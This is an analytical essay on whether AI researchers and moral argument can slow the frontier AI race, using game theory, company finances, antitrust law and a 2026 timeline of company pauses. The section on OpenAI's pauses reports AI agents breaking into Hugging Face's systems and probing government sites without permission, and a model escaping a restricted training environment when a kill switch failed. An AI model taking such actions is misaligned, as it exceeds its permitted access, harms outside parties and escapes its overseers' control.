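The result is small because departing staff are easy to replace in the example, which becomes less realistic as more people leave. If half the staff left and the company could replace only 30 per cent of them, with people 60 per cent as productive, output would fall by 41 per cent. That is almost fifteen times the fall in the example, from five times as many departures.

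The loss also depends on who leaves. Suppose the departing tenth had produced 30 per cent of the output, and the company replaced nine-tenths of them with people 80 per cent as productive as its average researcher. The replacements would contribute 7.2 per cent of the original output, so the company would lose 22.8 per cent. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, the people most likely to be persuaded are also among the hardest to replace. They also tend to have the most shares to lose and the strongest reason to believe they can do more good by staying.

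If a company fills its vacancies by hiring from a rival, the rival then has the vacancies, so the company's own figures understate the loss to the field as a whole. But the example assumes that people do all the research. If AI systems did half of it and could continue without the staff who left, the loss would shrink from 2.8 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Researchers who intend to use their scarcity as leverage therefore have a reason to do so early.

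*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have researchers pledge to stop work together once a stated condition is met. Until then they would keep their jobs, so nobody would have to give up a position that someone else could fill within a month. The author argues that each stage of the plan would help even if the walkout never happened. The first stage, a survey, could tell researchers how many of their colleagues would join them.

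The author's first list of companies to include is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, though the author is unsure about the last two, which are Chinese. Western researchers might refuse to pledge if the plan left out the Chinese companies, but Chinese researchers may be less willing or less able to take part. A trigger that required all seven companies could therefore fail because of one, just as Szilard's plan failed because of one group. But a walkout could tolerate a refusal better than his plan did, because a company that carried on alone would still lack the work of the researchers who had stopped elsewhere, whereas one published paper revealed what everyone else was trying to hide.

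## Why competing companies keep going

According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understood the danger of their work and continued because they were in a race. A company in a race has to guess what its rivals will do before it can judge what it would lose by slowing down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how strong a moral conviction would have to be to change the company's decision.

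### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or race. The table gives one company's payoff, and the other faces the same choices. The numbers are made up.

| This company | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 4 | 0 |
| Races | 5 | 2 |

If the rival slows, a company gets 5 by racing, because it wins customers from the rival, and 4 by slowing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have got 4 by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the industry. A bare promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking it.

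Suppose the people who run the company come to believe that racing is wrong, which lowers its value to them by m, in the same units. Racing is then worth 5 − m if the rival slows and 2 − m if the rival races.

If m is below 1, racing is still better in both cases. The executives feel worse and behave as before. If m is between 1 and 2, the company prefers to slow down against a rival that slows and to race against one that races, which makes this an assurance game. Let p be the probability, in the company's judgement, that the rival will slow down. Slowing then brings 4p on average and racing brings 3p + 2 − m, so the company slows down if

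p ≥ 2 − m

When m is 1.5, the company slows down only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to slow down too. When m is above 2, the company slows down whatever it expects its rival to do.

In this game, the three positions on moral argument are different guesses about m. People who expect it to fail think m will stay below 1 in the companies that matter. People who think it works only if rivals slow together put m between 1 and 2, and people who think it can work without coordination put m above 2. The game also shows why moral argument can appear useless for a long time. Raising m from 0.2 to 0.9 changes nothing an outsider could observe, but a further rise to 1.1 makes the company willing to slow down if it is 90 per cent sure its rival will too. As m rises further, the company needs to be less sure of this.

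One company's conviction can also change what its rival does. If company A has an m of 2.5, it slows down whatever its rival does. A rival with an m of 1.2 that knows this will slow down too, but one with an m of 0.5 will race and take the market.

The game is too simple in at least two ways. An executive may find racing less wrong when the rival is also racing, because someone else would do the work anyway or because she thinks her company is more careful. Suppose m is 2.5 when the rival slows but only 1.5 when it races. A company that would otherwise have slowed whatever its rival did now slows only if it thinks the rival has at least a 25 per cent chance of slowing.

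There are also more than two companies. With an m of 1.5, a company slows down if it is 80 per cent sure that its only rival will too. Suppose instead that it has four rivals, is 80 per cent sure of each independently, and expects a single racer to spoil the arrangement. It then sees only a 41 per cent chance that all four will slow down, so it races.

Executives' public statements suggest an assurance game, but the evidence is weak. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, interpret these answers to mean that each company would slow down if its rivals did. But Amodei's answer fits the prisoner's dilemma equally well,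 since companies in that game also prefer a mutual pause (a payoff of 4) to a mutual race (a payoff of 2). In June, Anthropic's research institute came closer to describing an assurance game, though its statement has not yet been tested. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the institute as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same.

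### Fear of a shared disaster

A company might hold back out of fear for itself, with no moral conviction at all. Suppose that if either company races, both face a danger with an expected cost of d. A company that slows alone now gets −d, and one that races alongside its rival gets 2 − d. Against a racing rival, racing is better by 2 however large d is. Against a rival that slows, slowing is better once d passes 1. The company therefore slows down if

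p ≥ 2 / (1 + d)

When d is 9, a company needs only a 20 per cent chance that its rival will slow down, and when d is 99, it needs 2 per cent.

Fear can thus make a company slow down even when it has only slight evidence that its rival will do the same. But as in Grace's model, fear gives a company no reason to slow down alone unless a second racer adds to the danger. A company convinced that racing is wrong in itself has enough reason to slow down alone once m exceeds 2.

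*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players race regardless of how large the catastrophe would be. In its model, coming second is so damaging that waiting loses its value.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The two-company game treats racing as a single choice, but a company can race with more or fewer precautions. An early model of this, *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

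A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

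s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three with μ set at 2, so that differences in capability can count for up to twice as much as precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if teams know no capabilities | If each knows its own | If each knows everyone's |
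|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. But when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances. Risk also rises as μ, the importance of capability, falls. If capability hardly matters, teams can win only by taking risks, and they end up taking no precautions.

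Less obviously, teams can become less safe when they all know each other's capability. The leading team can then maintain a safety level equal to its capability advantage over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, an advantage of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is don't lower their safety level when it is close.

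Moral argument could change e, the enmity between companies in this model. If people in one company stopped caring whether they or a rival finished first, they would take more precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce enmity. A campaign that portrays one company as the villain could increase it, and so could the "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI that Coxon saw at Anthropic.

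The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once and the race ends when one team wins, whereas real companies release new AI systems every few months and watch one another. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, but some real precautions also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, the model also gives every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster, which assumes that the disaster hurts them all equally. An accident that ruined only the company responsible would leave its rivals with a much higher payoff. The model also leaves out the possibility that a team thinks racing is wrong in itself.

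### When companies can see each other slow down

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that respond to each other over time. Each advances until it chooses to stop for good, and every advance carries some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and the risk is high enough, neither goes on forever. A firm keeps going at least as long as another advance would, if its rival stood still, raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. Both firms have stopped by the point where the two are equal.

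If news of a stop arrives late, each firm wants to stop second, and with a long enough delay both may race until disaster strikes. The result then depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that its rival is the kind that might stop. With low trust, the firms always race to disaster. With intermediate trust, either stopping at once or racing to disaster can be stable. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A small improvement in transparency can do harm at intermediate trust, because it reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first.

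Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is closer to what Amodei means by pacing, because firms in its model can change speed at any time. Safety advances at a fixed fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger arises only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. At low risk, racing is the only stable outcome of the kinds they study. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, and at high risk only pacing is. Faster progress in safety favours pacing but does not by itself rule out a race.

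These firms care only about profit, and they would tolerate a great deal of danger. If the risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, the two firms earn more by pacing than by racing together only when the yearly risk of disaster exceeds

(1 − g)(α − β)

where α − β is the rate at which their profits grow when both go at full speed. Suppose that rate is 20 per cent a year and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. They would then do better racing at any risk up to about 10 per cent a year. In this model, a disaster costs a firm its future profits and nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of society's losses. Persuading executives to count them is what a moral argument from harm tries to do, and here it would not need to make them indifferent to profit.

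The paper also finds that pacing is harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities until release, because a long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can react. The 2013 finding that information is dangerous applies to a different situation, in which a team chooses its precautions once and can only use information about its rivals to judge how much risk to take. AI companies can change speed every month, so they can use that information to check that their rivals are still holding back. They therefore have more to gain from openness than the 2013 model implies. Embedded evaluators who could publish what they found would shorten the delay.

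### The money at stake in 2026

The payoffs in these models stand for revenue, investment and survival. The table gives recent figures for the two companies whose finances depend most directly on frontier AI models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | about $13.5 billion |
| Value of the company | $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion sought from investors |

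Anthropic's revenue and loss come from its filing to sell shares, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The other figures come from press reports collected by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Both losses include pay in shares, which is probably why Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives a lower operating loss for OpenAI, $10.9 billion.

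Anthropic took in twelve times as much as a year earlier, but it had also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, which would not cover that bill even without other costs. Anthropic therefore needs more growth or outside funding to meet its commitments. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), though Dina puts the sum at more than $100 billion. Anthropic could afford to fall behind for some months, but several years without growth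 would be hard to finance.

OpenAI has less financial leeway. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 figure is based on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled while spending stayed the same, OpenAI would need $75 billion that year. Dina reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round and has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It has also postponed the public share offering that might have raised the money.

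Money on this scale changes the payoffs in the two-company game. If falling behind would leave a company unable to pay its debts, the payoff for slowing alone falls, say from 0 to −1. The company's conviction then has to exceed 3, rather than 2, for it to slow down whatever its rival does. If a lone racer could also expect more than 5, because customers switch quickly to the best model, even a company sure its rival would slow down would need more conviction to do the same. Every long-term contract for computing power makes it more expensive for a company to change its mind later.

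How much a slowdown would cost the companies is harder to estimate. Some of their growth comes from new customers for existing models, and that growth would continue. Training fewer models would also save money. Recent price cuts give one hint of what a company might lose by standing still. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. That is roughly a tenth of the revenue that higher usage added. A company that stopped improving its models while others continued would probably have to cut prices much further.

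The companies also face outside pressure to continue. Axios estimated in July that about 40 per cent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so many people who have never used a frontier model would lose savings if investors concluded that progress was about to slow. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may legally weigh a stated mission against profit, but the companies' need for cash limits them more than their legal duties do.

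### Safety policies and less careful rivals

Several companies have written rules for what they will do if a rival does not hold back. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, promised that the company would not train or release more capable models until it had safeguards to match. The October 2024 version said that if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that it would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

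In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind likewise said in its revised framework of February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

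Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its promise to stop by itself whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and made any delay conditional on being ahead of its competitors and considering the risk of catastrophe significant. Four months later it made its public offer to slow down if others verifiably did.

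A company in an assurance game would write rules like these. They protect it from losing everything to a careless competitor, and without that protection it might have promised nothing. But when several companies have such rules, one careless developer can release all the others from their precautions. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has been careless, when it would profit from deciding that the rival has. The reasoning that a company adds little to a danger others have already created is the argument from replaceability again, and it has the same weakness when several companies rely on it.

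In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the charter defines neither such a project nor what counts as close. OpenAI can therefore always decide that no rival qualifies.

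### Competition law

An enforceable contract to slow down would solve the prisoner's dilemma, though American law may forbid it. Both companies could safely promise to slow down if breaking the promise meant paying more than they would gain by racing.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the companies' reasons, including agreements to limit output. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, argues that a joint pause is such an agreement, because the companies would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

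The legal danger depends on how the companies design the pause. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a formal commitment, a court could condemn it outright. A middle version, in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, is easier to defend but still lets one company's failed test hold back another's products. The features that would let companies trust a pause, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove in court that they had an agreement.

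Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about frontier AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. State attorneys general could also sue, even if the federal government chose not to.

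Companies that avoid a signed contract still face the risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the Justice Department's view in cases about competitors sharing information is that companies can act in concert simply by showing that they accept an invitation to act together. A court that extended this view to AI might treat a rival's public acceptance of Anthropic's June offer as an agreement. Subscribers have already sued four AI companies over their leaders' public support for slowing down, although the subscribers do not object to any company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

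Existing antitrust exceptions are too narrow. One law protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. Another, a federal law on joint research, protects some collaborations from being automatically ruled illegal and limits damages, but Felstead points out that it excludes agreements to restrict output. He proposes that Congress extend it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, with time limits and review. State attorneys general oppose exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations*. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the companies could not obtain an individual exemption in Europe because the EU abolished them in 2004.

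Competition law is a real obstacle to a binding pause between rivals, but it explains only part of their behaviour. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. A company reluctant to join a pause only because of legal doubt could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials give their view of a specific plan before anyone carries it out. If several companies submitted a detailed plan for a joint slowdown, that would be better evidence of their willingness than another public statement.

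Congress could remove most of the legal difficulty by ordering developers to stop at a stated level of capability, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Penalties would also make up for weak conviction. In the two-company game, a company with an m of 0.8 races whatever its rival does. Adding a fine of 0.5 for racing brings the total to 1.3, and the company will then slow down if it is at least 70 per cent sure that its rival will too. That confidence is easier to reach because its rival faces the same fine.

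## What companies did after calls to slow down

The leading AI companies have faced several public calls to slow down, and what they did afterwards is some indirect evidence of their executives' convictions. But it is hard to know what they would have done without those calls. A company may pause because an argument persuaded its managers, because one of its systems failed, or because it is short of chips or money.

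### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

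No leading company announced a pause. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, and Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. But the letter need not have caused these delays. Altman also criticised it, and the time needed to assemble chips and prepare a larger training run is enough to explain them.

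Seven companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments in July 2023, and the White House (2023) announced commitments from eight more in September. The companies agreed to measures such as testing models before release and protecting the weights from theft, but the commitments did not cover the speed of development. The letter may have helped prompt these commitments, but ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, so the government would probably have approached the companies anyway.

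In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, but the heads of the leading companies did not. Within a week OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released stronger models in November. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached the first target on time by its own measure.

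The statement was a weaker test than the 2023 letter. No company had a superintelligent system, so each could release a better model without clearly doing what the signatories opposed. The signatories also wanted a law, and no government passed one.

### OpenAI's pauses

The calls of 2026 came largely from inside the industry, and this time some training stopped. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains.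 On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

The table lists what OpenAI held back between July and September.

| What stopped | When | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | July, straight after the breach | Job by job over the following weeks |
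| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the breach | Two weeks later |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold by 18 August | 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | A later version, GPT-6.2, was out by mid-November |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date of the restart. In the same post, the company concluded that Astra had reached the critical level but that its safeguards were now good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale within days.

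Reports differ on the cause of the September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents that had visited government websites without permission. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces it to a separate incident on 20 September, in which a model escaped a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed. The second account fits the dates better because the pause began on 20 September.

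These pauses were real but covered only some research. OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Yet Kahn reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level in mid-August, when the largest run was on hold. Some of those experiments may have been about safety, since OpenAI moved safety work into its secured systems first. Still, a company can apparently stop its biggest training run while much of its other research speeds up.

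A permanent safeguard could slow research more than either pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, the monitored work would fall to about 83 per cent of its former level. In Gan's model, where speed depends on the square root of research computing power, progress would be about 9 per cent slower. Over a year, the delay would be roughly a month, compared with 25 days for the August and September pauses together. This overstates the effect, because OpenAI does not monitor all its research computing this way, but monitoring continues after a pause ends.

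### Other explanations for the August pause

Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that a cynic might say the companies wanted to shut out competitors, cut their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of computing power. He also thought they might be alarmed by what their newest models could do.

OpenAI did have a shortage of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks earlier. If it had paused training to free chips for customers, it would more likely have kept the run on hold and accepted the subscribers.

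The Chinese journalist 史 (2026) gave a less flattering explanation. *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？*, a report on the August announcement, described such pauses as the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off their models. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to train does advertise its power, but it also worries customers and regulators, and a failed kill switch makes a model harder to sell. The article also shows why pauses need careful counting. OpenAI had already announced a halt to some Astra work on 7 August, and the two announcements partly covered the same period.

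As an explanation for the pause, cost-cutting fits the evidence least well. OpenAI spent more on security and monitoring during the pause and resumed the expensive run as soon as it met its new requirements.

### From the September endorsements to the White House accord

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made his own call on 6 September, saying he hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" and expected this to happen. He also saw a strong case for training smarter models quickly to build defences. Five days later, the public learned that Altman had talked to his staff about a joint safety pause.

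Amodei's essay appeared on the morning of 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Hassabis said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk's reply was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. None of the three named a speed, a date or a model he would delay.

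Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Their refusal would be weaker evidence than he suggested, because a company in an assurance game would also carry on until it trusted its rivals to slow down too, even if its leaders were sincere.

Altman had meanwhile told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The decision looks costly, given how much cash OpenAI needs, but OpenAI might also have feared that investors would offer too little because of its large losses. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering in November. Postponing a share sale does not by itself slow research, though a shortage of money might later.

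People calling for a slowdown also asked for government help, but President Trump refused to limit development. On 16 September, ABC News listed his opposition among the obstacles to slowing down. On 29 September, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that would be bigger than the industrial revolution.

On 21 September, Huamani reported on the antitrust lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called. The suit gives each company a reason to describe any later pause as an independent response to its own safety problem, whatever it has learned about its rivals' intentions. That makes the companies' explanations for a pause harder to trust.

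A week later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which also increased concern about unauthorised behaviour. The next day Altman told CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

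That same day, 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Its voluntary steps include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Some of the companies were already doing part of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that no court could enforce it.

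In December the six companies agreed that, by the 31st, each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

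A company could meet every one of these deadlines while training new models as fast as its chips allow. Similarly, when people called for a pause in 2023, the companies promised safety measures. Such promises may make the work less dangerous, and an auditor could later help rivals trust each other, but the promises are poor evidence that the calls reduced the amount of capability research.

### The releases of October and November

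Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November. The first came about three weeks after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. Selected users could try another, Gemini 4 Carbon, from 28 October. It scored nine points above its predecessor and took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. By 18 November two rivals, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were ahead of Google's newest model.

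The autumn releases are weak evidence that the September calls failed. The first stage of training alone can take months, so the companies had probably done much of the work on these models before 12 September. If Google had decided that day to train more slowly, its autumn releases might have looked the same. The models released in 2027 will be better evidence, as will Anthropic's delay to the first stage of training for its next system, if it lasts until January as planned.

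The companies could have held back finished models, though, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. They released many instead, which suggests the endorsements did not change what they were willing to sell.

### How to measure the pace

A count of releases is the easiest measure to collect, but also one of the easiest to distort. A company can divide one advance into several versions, or keep a strong model for its own researchers and release nothing. The main improvement in a new version may also be a lower price. Gemini 4 Neon, the last of Google's four, performed about as well as the leading Claude models as a coding agent but cost about half as much per task.

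Benchmark indices, which combine a model's scores on several tests, come closer to measuring capability, but they leave out models that outsiders cannot test. Moving from 50 to 59 on an index may also take far more or far less research than moving from 80 to 89, depending on how hard the remaining questions are. If a company trains its models to do well on the tests, the score can rise faster than the ability people care about.

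Computing power is harder to hide because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. An 11-day pause would not appear in the figures, but a lasting change of plan should, since a company that meant to train fewer large models could order fewer chips. Anthropic's $895.4 billion of spending commitments show no sign of such a change. However, they are evidence about K, in Gan's terms, and not about x, because they do not show how much of the computing power will go to research and how much to customers. A company could keep buying chips and still slow its research by lowering x.

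The companies have also begun to publish their own measures. Kahn reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on running agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Kahn describes the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI calls them effort. In more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once.

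Research effort can grow much more than progress does. Suppose people must still do 40 per cent of the research themselves, at their old speed, and agents do the rest instantly. The research then goes 2.5 times as fast (1/0.4), and adding more agents cannot speed it up further. At that point, a company could triple its agent-workdays without progressing any faster. The number of agent-workdays is still useful for detecting a slowdown, because a company that was holding back automated research would probably let it fall.

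Anthropic described its own metrics five days after Amodei's essay (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). By December OpenAI and Anthropic were both sharing data on how quickly their models improve, but AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that they used different units. They also disagreed about when to slow down (Euronews, *Who decides when AI should slow down?*, 2026). Without a common unit, neither company can check whether the other has slowed as much as it has. A shared threshold matters even more, because even with perfect measurements, each company could believe it was not yet time to slow down.

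Companies' reports about themselves also need outside checking. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people in earlier research had struggled to answer such surveys accurately.

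In November METR published an assessment that is probably the best public evidence on pace. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Short pauses make little difference at that speed. If a company working twice as fast as last year stopped completely for 25 days, it would still make about 1.86 times as much progress that year as it did the year before.

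That result is less certain than the headline suggests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim for a company that wants the field to slow down, but the removals also leave rivals unable to judge for themselves how fast Anthropic is going, which they need to know before they can safely slow down with it.

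### Argument or accident

Only OpenAI's pauses are documented well enough to test, and accidents explain their timing better than the public calls do. The first restrictions came immediately after the July breach. In August OpenAI attributed its pause to the breach, Astra's possible cyber capability and rapid internal progress, and did not mention the statement that hundreds of its employees had signed three weeks earlier. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also attributes the pause to a model that escaped. In September, Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, but the next pause began eight days later, on the day of another escape.

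How the pauses ended also fits this explanation. OpenAI resumed its largest run once it had met new security requirements. Amodei had asked for more time for safety research to catch up with capabilities, which it could not have done in two weeks.

Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack, and its slowdown in early August had a different cause. OpenAI's evaluations produced a worrying result, and an existing rule specified how the company should respond. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its cyber capabilities. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, nine months after the open letter that no company had followed. The warnings of that year may have encouraged OpenAI to write the rule, though the published record does not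 establish this. If they did, argument slowed a model almost three years later.

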